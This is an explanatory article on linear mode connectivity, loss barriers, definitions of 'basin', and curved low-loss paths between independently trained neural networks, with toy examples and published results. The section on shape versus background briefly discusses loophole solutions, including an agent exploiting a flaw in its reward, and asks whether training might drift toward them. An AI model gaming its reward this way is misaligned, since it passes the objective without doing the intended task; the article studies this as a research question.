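# Linear mode connectivity and permutation symmetry: do different solutions of a neural network share one low-loss region?

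## Networks as points in weight space

A trained neural network corresponds to a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each of the network's adjustable parameters. Researchers who study mode connectivity ask whether a path connects two separately trained versions of a network, with the network performing well at every point along it. In linear mode connectivity, this path is a straight line.

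### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each kind of animal the photograph might show. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called its bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to the sum. Layer ℓ turns a list of numbers z_ℓ into z_{ℓ+1} = φ(W_ℓ z_ℓ + b_ℓ), where W_ℓ is a table of the layer's weights and b_ℓ is a list of its biases. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width.

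Consider a small network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, with one hidden layer of width 100 and ten outputs. It has 78,400 weights leading into the hidden layer, 1,000 leading out of it and 110 biases, for a total of 79,510 numbers. The word "weights" usually covers the biases too. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form a single point θ in a space of 79,510 dimensions, called weight space. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines weight space as the set of all possible weight values.

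Different points in weight space can represent the same function. For example, if a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, the network's output doesn't change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many such changes, including reordering hidden neurons.

The loss, L(θ), measures how badly the network with weights θ does on a given dataset. It may be the sum of the squared differences between outputs and correct answers, but for classifiers it is more often a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Training usually begins from random weights. In stochastic gradient descent, the training program picks a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in weight space in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, takes a short step in that direction, and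 repeats this many thousands of times. Because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random, two runs of the same program on the same data end at different points.

Developers often train a network on a large, general dataset (pretraining), then continue from the resulting weights, rather than random ones, on a smaller dataset for a particular job (fine-tuning). Several fine-tuned networks can therefore share a starting point. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining networks by operating on their weights, treats these separately from networks with independent random starts because they are much easier to average. Fine-tuning can also use reinforcement learning, which aims to increase a reward rather than reduce a loss. This changes little for the geometry, since one can treat the negative of the reward as a loss.

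### What a low loss leaves open

A network with a low loss on its training data may still do poorly on new data. In an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), the researchers replaced all the labels in an image dataset with random ones and kept the training settings the same. Several standard networks still reached zero training loss. They had memorized the examples and learned nothing from the labels that could help them classify new images. Practitioners therefore also measure the loss on a test set, which is data held back from training.

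The test set normally comes from the same source as the training set, so it contains the same accidental regularities. To find out whether a network depends on one of them, researchers need shifted data, in which they have deliberately changed something, such as the camera or the hospital that took the scans.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained copies of each system that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The copies did about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data, but some did much better than others on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. So networks with similar training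 and test loss can still behave quite differently on other inputs.

### Why there are infinitely many solutions

One equation in two unknowns, such as x + y = 10, has a line of solutions. Similarly, when a network has more weights than conditions to meet on its training data, its solutions generally form a surface in weight space. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) shows this for a network with n weights, a single output and d training examples, where n is larger than d. The weight settings that fit one example exactly generally form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. A setting that fits every example must lie on all d surfaces, and each additional surface generally removes one more dimension. This leaves a smooth surface of n − d dimensions on which the loss is zero.

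The theorem requires φ to be smooth, which excludes ReLU because of its corner at zero, though a rounded-off version qualifies. The result may hold only after an arbitrarily small change to the training labels. The zero-loss surface could also be empty, but Cooper ruled this out for layered networks that use a suitable φ and have a last hidden layer at least as wide as the number of training examples. Most networks in use are far narrower. A follow-up paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), states that if the network has b outputs, each example removes b dimensions instead of one. A smooth version of the digit network above, trained with squared loss on 1,000 images, would have to satisfy 10,000 conditions, and its exact solutions, if it has any, would generally form a surface of 69,510 dimensions.

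*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) examines the effect of spare capacity in shallow ReLU networks that learn to reproduce a target built from k neurons. A network with exactly k neurons has k! isolated best weight settings, which differ only in the order of their neurons. With even one more neuron, the best settings form a continuum.

A set of solutions can have the dimension Cooper's count predicts and still be disconnected. The smallest network for which the question makes sense has two weights in a row, f(x) = w₂w₁x. With one training example, input 1 and correct answer 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. These solutions form a hyperbola, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1, as predicted. One branch has both weights positive, and the other has both negative. Any continuous path between the branches, such as one from (1, 1)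 to (−1, −1), passes through a point where one of the weights is zero, and there the loss is 1. No zero-loss path therefore joins the two branches, even though both are infinite and every point on them gives the same function.

Training rarely reaches a loss of exactly zero, so a threshold is more practical. The low-loss set contains all weight settings whose loss on a given dataset is below some small number ε, and a solution is a point in this set that training has reached. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) uses the same criterion to define a minimizer. Because loss changes continuously with the weights, any setting below the threshold is surrounded by a small ball of settings that are also below the threshold. This holds even without more weights than conditions, which matters for large language models because their training text often contains many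 more words than they have weights.

Whether two solutions are connected can depend on the loss threshold ε. For the two-weight network, the low-loss set is two separate regions for any ε below 1 and a single region through the origin for any ε above 1. The low-loss set also depends on the dataset, so a point inside it for the training photographs can be far outside it for a shifted collection.

### Shape or background

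In most collections of photographs, cows usually appear on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that handle ordinary pictures of cows well but fail when the cow is on a beach, because they learned to use grass as part of the evidence for "cow". Such a classifier can use the animal's shape or the background, and either will produce the right label as long as the two agree.

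A network's strategy is the set of features or rules it relies on, and only inputs on which those features point to different answers can reveal it. An intended solution does the task the designers meant, which here is recognizing the animal by its shape. A loophole solution scores well on the training objective in some other way. Image classification researchers mostly call this a "shortcut". "Loophole" is broader and also covers an agent that exploits a flaw in its reward. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) likewise includes reinforcement learning among the fields where shortcuts occur.

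Networks can classify ordinary photographs from the background alone, but only with limited accuracy. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images from which they had removed the object. These networks reached about 40 to 50% accuracy on nine classes, where guessing would give 11%. The background therefore carries a lot of information, but not nearly enough for a low loss.

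A network can memorize the training examples that its general rule gets wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water. The bird matches the scene in about 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and scene was 60.0%. So the network had fitted the exceptions in its training set without learning a rule that worked reliably on new ones.

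*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives a plausible explanation for this. Once the network can confidently label most examples from the background, their loss flattens out, leaving little gradient for learning features of the bird itself. The network then overfits the few examples for which the background predicts the wrong label.

A more recent experiment, in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), comes closer to the clean case because it left the mismatched birds out of the training set, so that bird and background agreed in every image. A pretrained ResNet50 trained in the ordinary way on these images had 33.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. When Roder and Schweighofer instead trained on images in which they had cut out the birds and pasted them onto other backgrounds,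 accuracy on the worst combination was about 92%. Both networks have the same architecture, so they are points in one weight space. The second network also does well on birds against their usual backgrounds, since its accuracy is at least about 92% on every combination. Still, 92% accuracy is compatible with a loss well above zero, and a strict enough threshold might exclude that network from the low-loss set of the original images.

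A more recent network also has this weakness. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL, which handles both images and text, without training it on the birds. Even with an instruction to ignore the background, it scored only 70.6% on the worst combination.

The two strategies need not fit the training data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show, so the ink can predict the diagnosis better than the skin does. A low enough loss threshold would then include the loophole solution and exclude the intended one. The same can happen when a reward is higher for exploiting a bug than for doing the job. Asking whether the two solutions are connected makes sense only at a threshold high enough to include both.

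Suppose one network classifies the training photographs by shape and another by background. Call their weight settings θ_shape and θ_background, much as Lubana and colleagues do. The two settings might lie in separate regions, like the branches of a hyperbola, so that every path between them passes through weights that fail on the training photographs. Or they might be two ends of one region, with networks in between that fit the training data using some mixture of shape and background.

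Whether the solutions share one low-loss region could matter a great deal for training. If they lie in separate low-loss regions, a network that starts near the intended solution might stay there, because leaving would mean passing through higher loss. If they lie in the same region, further training might gradually move the network toward the loophole without raising the training loss.

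## What "connected" and "same basin" mean

A set is path-connected if every two points in it are joined by a continuous path inside the set. The path can bend in any way. When the low-loss set is path-connected, one can gradually change the weights from any solution to any other while keeping the loss below the threshold ε. Otherwise the set consists of separate pieces, called components, with no low-loss path between them. The two branches of the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 are the two components of that network's zero-loss set.

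A single low-loss path is enough to show that two solutions are connected, but showing that they are not connected requires ruling out every possible path. This is easy for the hyperbola but infeasible by measurement in a network with millions of weights. Many experiments therefore test the straight line between the solutions, since there is only one and a few dozen measurements show roughly how the loss varies along it. High loss on that line does not rule out a curved path where the loss stays low.

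### The loss barrier

Interpolation between θ_A and θ_B gives the networks (1−λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ running from 0 to 1. It averages weights, not outputs, so each point on the line is a new network that may behave quite unlike either end. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier as

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ of { L((1−λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1−λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)] }.

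The first term is the loss of the interpolated network. The term in square brackets is the loss it would have if the loss changed at a steady rate from one end of the line to the other. If both ends have a loss of 0.1 and the highest loss on the line is 0.9, the barrier is 0.8.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) uses an earlier version of the barrier: the highest error on the line minus the plain average of the errors at the two ends. For losses, this means subtracting ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]. The two versions agree when the ends are equally good. If the ends have losses of 0.1 and 0.5 and the loss rises at a constant rate between them, the plain-average version gives a barrier of 0.2, while the formula above gives zero, which is why Entezari and colleagues preferred it. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still uses the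 plain average, but for pairs with roughly equal losses, where the choice hardly matters.

Two solutions have linear mode connectivity (LMC) when the barrier between them is close to zero. If the barrier is exactly zero by the formula above, no network on the line between them has a higher loss than the worse of the two solutions, so the whole line lies in the low-loss set. If the barrier is small but positive, part of the line can fall outside the set. For example, if two solutions each have a loss of 0.09 and the barrier is 0.02, a point between them has a loss of 0.11, which is outside the set if ε is 0.1.

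### An example with two hidden units

Take the linear network f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. The first hidden unit multiplies the input by a₁, and the output layer multiplies the result by b₁. The second unit does the same with a₂ and b₂. Training on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with squared error gives the loss

L = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)².

Weight space has four dimensions here, and the zero-loss set has three, as Cooper's count predicts.

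Two solutions are P, with a = b = (1, 0), and Q, with a = b = (0, 1). Both compute f(x) = x, but P uses only the first unit and Q uses only the second.

On the straight line from P to Q, a = b = (1−λ, λ). The output for x = 1 is (1−λ)² + λ², which equals 1 − 2λ(1−λ), so the loss is 4λ²(1−λ)². This is zero at both ends and peaks at 0.25 when λ = ½. At that midpoint, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both ½, so each unit contributes ¼ and the output is ½ instead of 1.

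A curved path between P and Q avoids the barrier. Let a = b = (cos t, sin t), with t going from 0 to π/2. The output for x = 1 is cos²t + sin²t = 1 at every t, so the loss is zero along the whole quarter circle. P and Q are therefore in the same component, even though the straight line between them has a barrier of 0.25.

Reordering the neurons also removes the barrier. Swapping Q's two neurons, along with their weights, leaves its function unchanged and makes its weights identical to P's.

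Every zero-loss solution of this network, meaning any pair of vectors a and b with a·b = 1, is connected to P. We can first move b in a straight line to a/|a|², which keeps a·b at 1 throughout. We then scale a to length 1 and b by the inverse factor, which makes them the same vector. Finally, we rotate both together to (1, 0). With only one hidden unit, the first two steps still work but the rotation doesn't, because the only numbers of length 1 are 1 and −1, with no continuous path of such numbers between them. The solutions therefore form two separate branches of ab = 1. In the larger network, the second unit can keep a·b at 1 while the first unit's weights change sign.

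Entezari and colleagues cite a more general theorem of this kind. If a network is just wide enough to fit its task exactly, adding one neuron to each layer joins all its isolated, reordered solutions into a single connected set.

Width alone does not guarantee that the zero-loss set is connected. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) studies linear networks with l layers in which the input, the output and every hidden layer have the same width h. If the data have full rank, the zero-loss set has 2^(l−1) components, however large h is. This is because every weight matrix in a zero-loss solution must be invertible, and its determinant can't change sign without passing through zero. The argument doesn't apply to the two-unit network because it has more hidden units than inputs. Connections that bypass layers can also reduce the number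 of components. In a chain of three single weights, adding a connection around the first two reduces the number from four to three.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of networks, two solutions in the same component can have an arbitrarily high barrier between them. In the one-unit network, for example, the weight settings (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are on the same branch of the hyperbola and compute the same function. Halfway between them, the weights are 50.5 and 0.505, so the output for x = 1 is about 25.5 and the loss is about 600. A barrier this high requires very unequal weights, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that stochastic gradient descent may reach only a small part of the zero-loss set.

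### Rival meanings of "basin"

"Basin" suggests a bowl that rises on every side. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, remark that the literature often uses the word loosely for any area of relatively low loss. Even among more careful uses, whether P and Q share a basin depends on the definition.

Some researchers use "basin" to mean a connected component of the low-loss set. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) trained small networks to satisfy a differential equation. The straight line between two separately trained solutions had a high barrier, but they found a curve connecting them along which the loss stayed flat, and they concluded that the solutions lie in the same basin. By this standard, P and Q are also in the same basin. Such a region need not look much like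 a bowl. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard started from one solution, repeatedly stepped in the flattest direction, and got about 20 units away while the loss changed by less than 10⁻⁹. The starting solution was only about 8 units from the origin.

Entezari and colleagues and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) instead place two solutions in the same basin when the straight line between them has no barrier. Under this definition, P and Q are in different basins, and so are Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard's two solutions.

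A third meaning comes from the study of dynamical systems, where a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which descent reaches the same minimum. These starting points can have a high loss. In the one-unit network, if descent takes very small steps, the sum of the two weights never changes sign, so every start with a positive sum ends on the positive branch, including (3, −2), where the loss is 49. But "the same minimum" is ambiguous when minima form a continuum. The difference between the squares of the two weights also stays constant during this descent, so if each point on the branch counts as a separate minimum, its basin is only a curve.

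Random batches make this meaning even harder to apply. Frankle and colleagues trained copies of a network from the same initial weights, varying only the order of the data and the random alterations made to the images. For all but the smallest of their networks, the error on the line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing, so the initial weights did not determine which linearly connected region training would reach. This was determined soon afterwards, though. When copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, shared the first 3% of training before splitting off, they ended with almost no barrier between them.

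Neyshabur and colleagues give a formal definition that is closer to the picture of a bowl. They require a basin to be a convex set S, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. They chose this because earlier work had found curved low-loss paths between any two solutions tried, so a definition that allowed curves would put everything in one basin. S is an (ε, δ)-basin if it meets three conditions:

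- The loss at a random point of S differs from the average loss over S by at most ε on average.
- If one draws a line through two random points of S, follows it to the edge of S and adds random noise of typical size δ to the weights there, the loss is on average at least 2ε above the average over S.
- If one continues along that line past the edge, by a random distance of typical size δ, the loss is again on average at least 2ε higher.

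The first condition requires the loss to be roughly constant inside S, and the other two require it to rise beyond the boundary of S. All three concern averages, so S can still contain a narrow spike of high loss.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, drop the walls and concentrate on the interior. Their ε-convex basin is a convex set S in which, for any points w₁, …, w_k and any non-negative weightings α₁, …, α_k that sum to 1,

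L(α₁w₁ + … + α_k w_k) ≤ ε + α₁L(w₁) + … + α_k L(w_k).

So the loss at the average of any number of points exceeds the average of their losses by at most ε. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary definition of a convex function. The segment between P and Q meets the condition only if ε is at least 0.25.

Neither formal definition requires the loss to be low. A flat region of high loss surrounded by even higher loss can satisfy Neyshabur and colleagues' conditions, and if the loss were convex everywhere, all of weight space would be an ε-convex basin. Researchers have to state the level of loss or error separately, as Neyshabur and colleagues do when they report an average test error of 21% for the basin of one pair of fine-tuned image classifiers.

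Juneja and colleagues also define a convexity gap, which is the largest loss barrier on any part of the line between two networks:

CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max of B(θ, θ′) over all pairs of points θ, θ′ on the line from θ_A to θ_B.

The convexity gap can reveal bumps that the ordinary barrier misses. Suppose two networks each have a loss of 1. Along the line between them, the loss falls to 0, climbs back to 1 at the midpoint, falls to 0 again and returns to 1. The loss never rises above its value at the ends, so the barrier is zero. But the part of the line between the two low points has a barrier of 1, so the gap is 1. In Juneja and colleagues' experiments on fine-tuned language models, the gap sorted the models into clearer groups than the barrier did.

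From here on, "basin" means a set of solutions whose weighted averages also have low loss. P and Q are in one component, but they are in the same basin only if the threshold for low loss is above 0.25.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Juneja and colleagues prove that the convexity gap between any two points in an ε-convex basin is at most ε. The converse doesn't hold, because the average of three solutions can be a bad network even if the barrier between each pair is zero.

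A chain of three weights, f(x) = w₃w₂w₁x, shows this. If it is trained to output 0 for the input 1, the loss is (w₁w₂w₃)². The settings (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) are all solutions. On the line between any two of them, one of the three weights stays at zero, so the loss is zero. The barrier and the convexity gap are therefore zero for every pair. But the average of all three solutions, at the center of the triangle they form, is (1, 1, 1), where the loss is 1.

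Something similar happens in real networks. Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through three fine-tuned language models. The loss rose in the middle of the triangle even when all three models came from the same well-connected group, though less than when they came from a mix of groups. This rise matters when averaging more than two models. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that most evidence for LMC between separately trained networks concerns one pair at a time.

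A stricter test samples the whole convex hull of a set of solutions, which consists of all their weighted averages. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) includes work by Yunis and colleagues from 2022 that found a high-dimensional hull of low loss between the end points of several training runs. However, only a small number of correct predictions were common to all the end points of a hull, even though each network was accurate on its own. Networks in one basin can therefore differ a lot in which inputs they get right.

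### How the verdict depends on the measurement

LMC requires a barrier "close to zero", and researchers differ on what is close enough. Frankle and colleagues accept a rise in error of up to 2 percentage points, partly to allow for noise. According to Sharma and colleagues, the usual threshold is the noise expected from estimating the loss on a finite sample. They also use a relative standard, calling two networks "essentially" linearly connected when reordering the neurons lowers the barrier substantially.

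The barrier also depends on the dataset used to measure it. If the two-unit network is measured on the input 2, with correct answer 2, every error doubles and every squared error quadruples, so the barrier between P and Q is 1 instead of 0.25. In larger networks, training and test data can lead to different conclusions about whether two solutions are connected. Frankle and colleagues split copies of Inception-v3, an image classifier, at various stages of training. The finished copies were linearly connected in test error if they had split after the first 16% of training, but they did not meet the same threshold for training error at any splitting point tried. For three smaller networks, the two datasets gave essentially the same result.

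Loss and accuracy can give different barriers even on the same data. An accuracy barrier measures how far accuracy drops along the line. It can't exceed 1, as *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) notes, whereas a loss barrier has no upper limit. Suppose the two-unit network classifies inputs by the sign of its output. On the line from P to Q, the output is always between half of x and x, so its sign is always right. The accuracy barrier is therefore zero, while the loss barrier is 0.25. Doubling the output at the midpoint would remove the error.

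Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found much the same effect in wide image classifiers that they had trained separately and averaged without reordering any neurons. The averaged networks were nearly as accurate as the originals, but their test loss was clearly higher. Averaging had shrunk the scores for all the classes, layer by layer, so the right class usually still had the highest score but got too little probability. When they multiplied all the scores by one constant, chosen using a fifth of the test set, the loss barrier on the rest fell to 0.066 for VGG-11 and 0.087 for ResNet-20. The accuracy barriers were 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points. Ito and colleagues regard both networks as linearly connected, but on average only VGG-11 would meet Frankle and colleagues' 2-point cutoff.

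A barrier also measures only the worst point on the line. Kiss and colleagues interpolated between pairs of wide ResNet-20 networks after reordering their neurons to match. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average a tenth of the way from one network to the other, then fell towards the middle.

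## Curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks

In the two-unit network, a quarter circle leads from P to Q around the barrier. Nobody can write down such a curve for two trained networks with millions of weights, so researchers search for one numerically. Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, built paths between networks trained on digits, small photographs and text. Their results suggested that the low-loss set stays connected throughout training, but that paths through it become more winding as the loss falls.

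Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* that it was difficult to keep even 80% test accuracy with this search for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. AlexNet is an image classifier, and CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They proposed a simpler search and tried it on stronger networks.

### Training the bend of a curve

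Garipov and colleagues keep the two trained networks θ_A and θ_B fixed and adjust one further weight setting, θ_C, which determines how the path bends. The path can be two straight segments that meet at θ_C, or a smooth curve that bends towards θ_C without reaching it:

φ(t) = (1−t)²θ_A + 2t(1−t)θ_C + t²θ_B, with t from 0 to 1.

The search is much like training a single network:

1. Put θ_C at the midpoint between θ_A and θ_B, so that the path starts out straight.
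2. Pick a random t and form the network φ(t).
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at φ(t) on a batch of training examples.
4. Multiply this gradient by 2t(1−t), the rate at which φ(t) moves when θ_C moves, and shift θ_C a short step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops falling.

This lowers the average loss along the path. The average could still be low if a short stretch had high loss, so Garipov and colleagues then measured the loss at 121 evenly spaced values of t.

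Even a single bend can greatly reduce the highest loss along the path. If two straight segments join P to Q and meet at (0.71, 0.71) on the quarter circle, the highest loss is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 on the direct line.

For VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, the test error on CIFAR-10 was about 7% at both ends. It rose to 90%, no better than guessing, on the straight line but stayed at about 7% along the smooth curve. The curves for the CIFAR-10 networks were 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as the straight line. The method also worked for a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. Its perplexity, a measure of error, was 79 at the ends, 616 at worst on the straight line and 84 at worst on the curve.

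Accuracy alone would have been too weak a test. In a ReLU network without normalization layers, all the weights and biases can be shrunk towards zero so that every class score shrinks by the same factor, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged until the weights reach exactly zero. A path can therefore run from any such network to the origin and out to any other, with accuracy falling below that of the worse network only at the origin. But the loss rises substantially along this path, as Garipov and colleagues note.

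Networks along these curves compute different functions. For ResNet-164, a deep image classifier, averaging the predictions of the two end networks gave a test error of 22.0% on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. Averaging the predictions of 50 networks along the path gave 21.0%, about as good as averaging those of three independently trained networks.

### Relaxing a chain of networks

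Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reached the same conclusion independently. They adapted a method from molecular physics for finding the easiest route between two stable states. The program starts with a few networks spaced evenly along the straight line between two trained ones, and then does the following:

1. Compute the loss gradient at each network in the chain and remove the part that points along the chain. Without this, networks would slide down towards the ends and leave few samples where the loss is highest.
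2. Move each network downhill in the remaining directions and space the chain evenly again.
3. After one or two thousand such steps, measure the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbors, and insert a new network wherever the loss is well above what its neighbors would suggest.

They ran 14 rounds of this for each pair, which cost about as much as training the network once.

The search sometimes gets stuck on a poor path. Draxler and colleagues dealt with this by joining paths end to end. If the loss peaks at 0.03 on a path from A to B and at 0.02 on a path from B to C, the joined path from A to C peaks at 0.03. They trained ten networks of each architecture, connected one to the other nine, and then looked for detours around the worst paths.

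The table shows some results from both groups. Garipov and colleagues' figures are for the smooth curve between one pair of networks, and the endpoint figure is for the worse of the two networks. Draxler and colleagues' figures are averages over the paths they kept. DenseNet, like ResNet, has connections that bypass layers.

| Network and data | Source | Training loss: ends | Training loss: highest on path | Test error: ends | Test error: highest on path |
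|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Garipov and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.04 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | Garipov and colleagues | 0.015 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | Garipov and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Draxler and colleagues | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | Draxler and colleagues | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
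| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | Draxler and colleagues | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

The loss of the DenseNets rises almost sixfold along the paths, but its peak of 0.0046 is still tiny compared with an untrained network's loss of 2.3. The paths show that the DenseNets are connected at ε = 0.01, but not whether they are connected at ε = 0.001.

Loss seemed to rise less along the paths between wider or deeper networks. For a network with one convolutional layer of 12 channels, Draxler and colleagues found that the training loss rose from 0.54 to 0.64 along the path. The rise was much smaller in the deep networks on CIFAR-10. Garipov and colleagues varied the width of the last three layers of a six-layer network from 300 to 1,000 neurons and found that the wider versions had flatter and shorter curves.

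Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, then tested networks trained with different recipes. They trained a reference VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and six variants, each with one change, such as batches of 4,000 images instead of 100, or much weaker weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero). A path with a single trained bend connected the reference network to each variant with high validation accuracy throughout. The variants are therefore connected to one another through the reference network.

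### Doubts about the early results and a slower search

Later attempts to repeat the 2018 experiments had mixed results. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) examined Garipov and colleagues' released code. Its training script uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights. When Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks this way, the cosine similarity between the networks' weights ranged from 0.45 to 0.98, depending on the layer. With different seeds, it was close to zero. When they used the bend method to connect two networks trained with different seeds, the training loss on the path rose above 1.15.

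This is a serious problem for anyone who relied on the script, but it doesn't establish what happened in the original experiments. Garipov and colleagues state that their networks had different random initializations and that they ran the curve experiments in TensorFlow, whereas the faulty script uses PyTorch. The high barriers on their straight lines don't prove that the initializations differed, since Frankle and colleagues found similar barriers between networks with the same initial weights. Still, the failed attempt with different seeds is a reason to rely less on the 2018 curves.

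Tian and colleagues also ran Draxler and colleagues' program with its standard settings four times on ResNet-20. The highest training losses were 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, far above the published average of 0.032. That average covers only the paths that remained after the search for detours, which may explain part of the gap.

Their own method doesn't try to shape a whole path at once. It walks from one network towards the other in thousands of small steps:

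1. Move the weights of some chosen layers slightly towards the destination.
2. Rescale each layer so that the variance of its weights is what it was before. Averaging unrelated weights shrinks them, which makes the next step harder.
3. Train on batches of data until the loss is below a set value or a maximum number of training steps is reached.
4. Rescale again and return to step 1.

The order in which the layers are moved matters most. Moving them all together works for LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, but fails for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For larger networks, Tian and colleagues recommend starting with the layers nearest the input and adding later ones in stages.

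They repeated the search at least ten times, with different pairs of networks, for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10. One was a compact transformer; most language models are also transformers. The training loss along the path stayed below 0.1 and followed nearly the same course in every repetition. With more computation and tuning, they found a path between two ResNet-18 networks on which the loss never exceeded 0.006. The method also worked on several newer image classifiers, and on networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay, though they repeated these tests fewer times.

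Finding such paths takes a lot of computation. The standard search for ResNet-18 took the equivalent of at least 3,584 passes through the training data, compared with 30 to train the network. The search also has to be given the final network in advance, so the existence of a path doesn't show whether ordinary training would ever follow it. Test loss also rose along the ResNet-18 paths, although training loss stayed low.

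### Image generators and image–text models

In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended this stepwise method to a diffusion model, which generates images of flowers by gradually removing noise, and to NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions. They moved the layers in an order suited to each model. The diffusion model first compresses an image and then expands it, so they moved corresponding layers from the two halves in nearby stages. For NanoCLIP, they alternated between the part that processes images and the part that processes text. They also replaced plain gradient descent with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

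They connected one pair of diffusion models and one pair of NanoCLIP models. Training loss along the paths stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion models and at or below 0.09 for NanoCLIP. Draxler and colleagues' method, adapted to the same models, gave paths with peak losses of 0.17 and 6.69, respectively.

The diffusion path didn't quite reach its endpoint, so Yao and colleagues checked the straight line across the remaining gap. The loss there peaked at 0.038, slightly higher than on the rest of the path. They also generated 1,000 images with each of 41 networks along the path. By a standard measure of image quality, the intermediate networks generally produced worse images than the networks at the ends, even though their training loss was about the same.

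### Solutions found by AdamW and Muon

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and different optimizers can favor different solutions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, a standard choice for language models, with Muon, a newer optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole and more evenly across directions. AdamW produced matrices in which a few directions were much stronger than the rest, while Muon spread the strength more evenly.

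In one study, researchers trained small GPT-2 language models with about 30 million parameters on five text collections. Before connecting two models, they matched them using reorderings and rotations that preserve each model's function. The straight line between the matched models still had a barrier of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding one trained bend to the path, as Garipov and colleagues had done, reduced the barrier to between 0.01 and 0.06. These paths end at a matched copy of the second model, so they don't by themselves connect the two original models.

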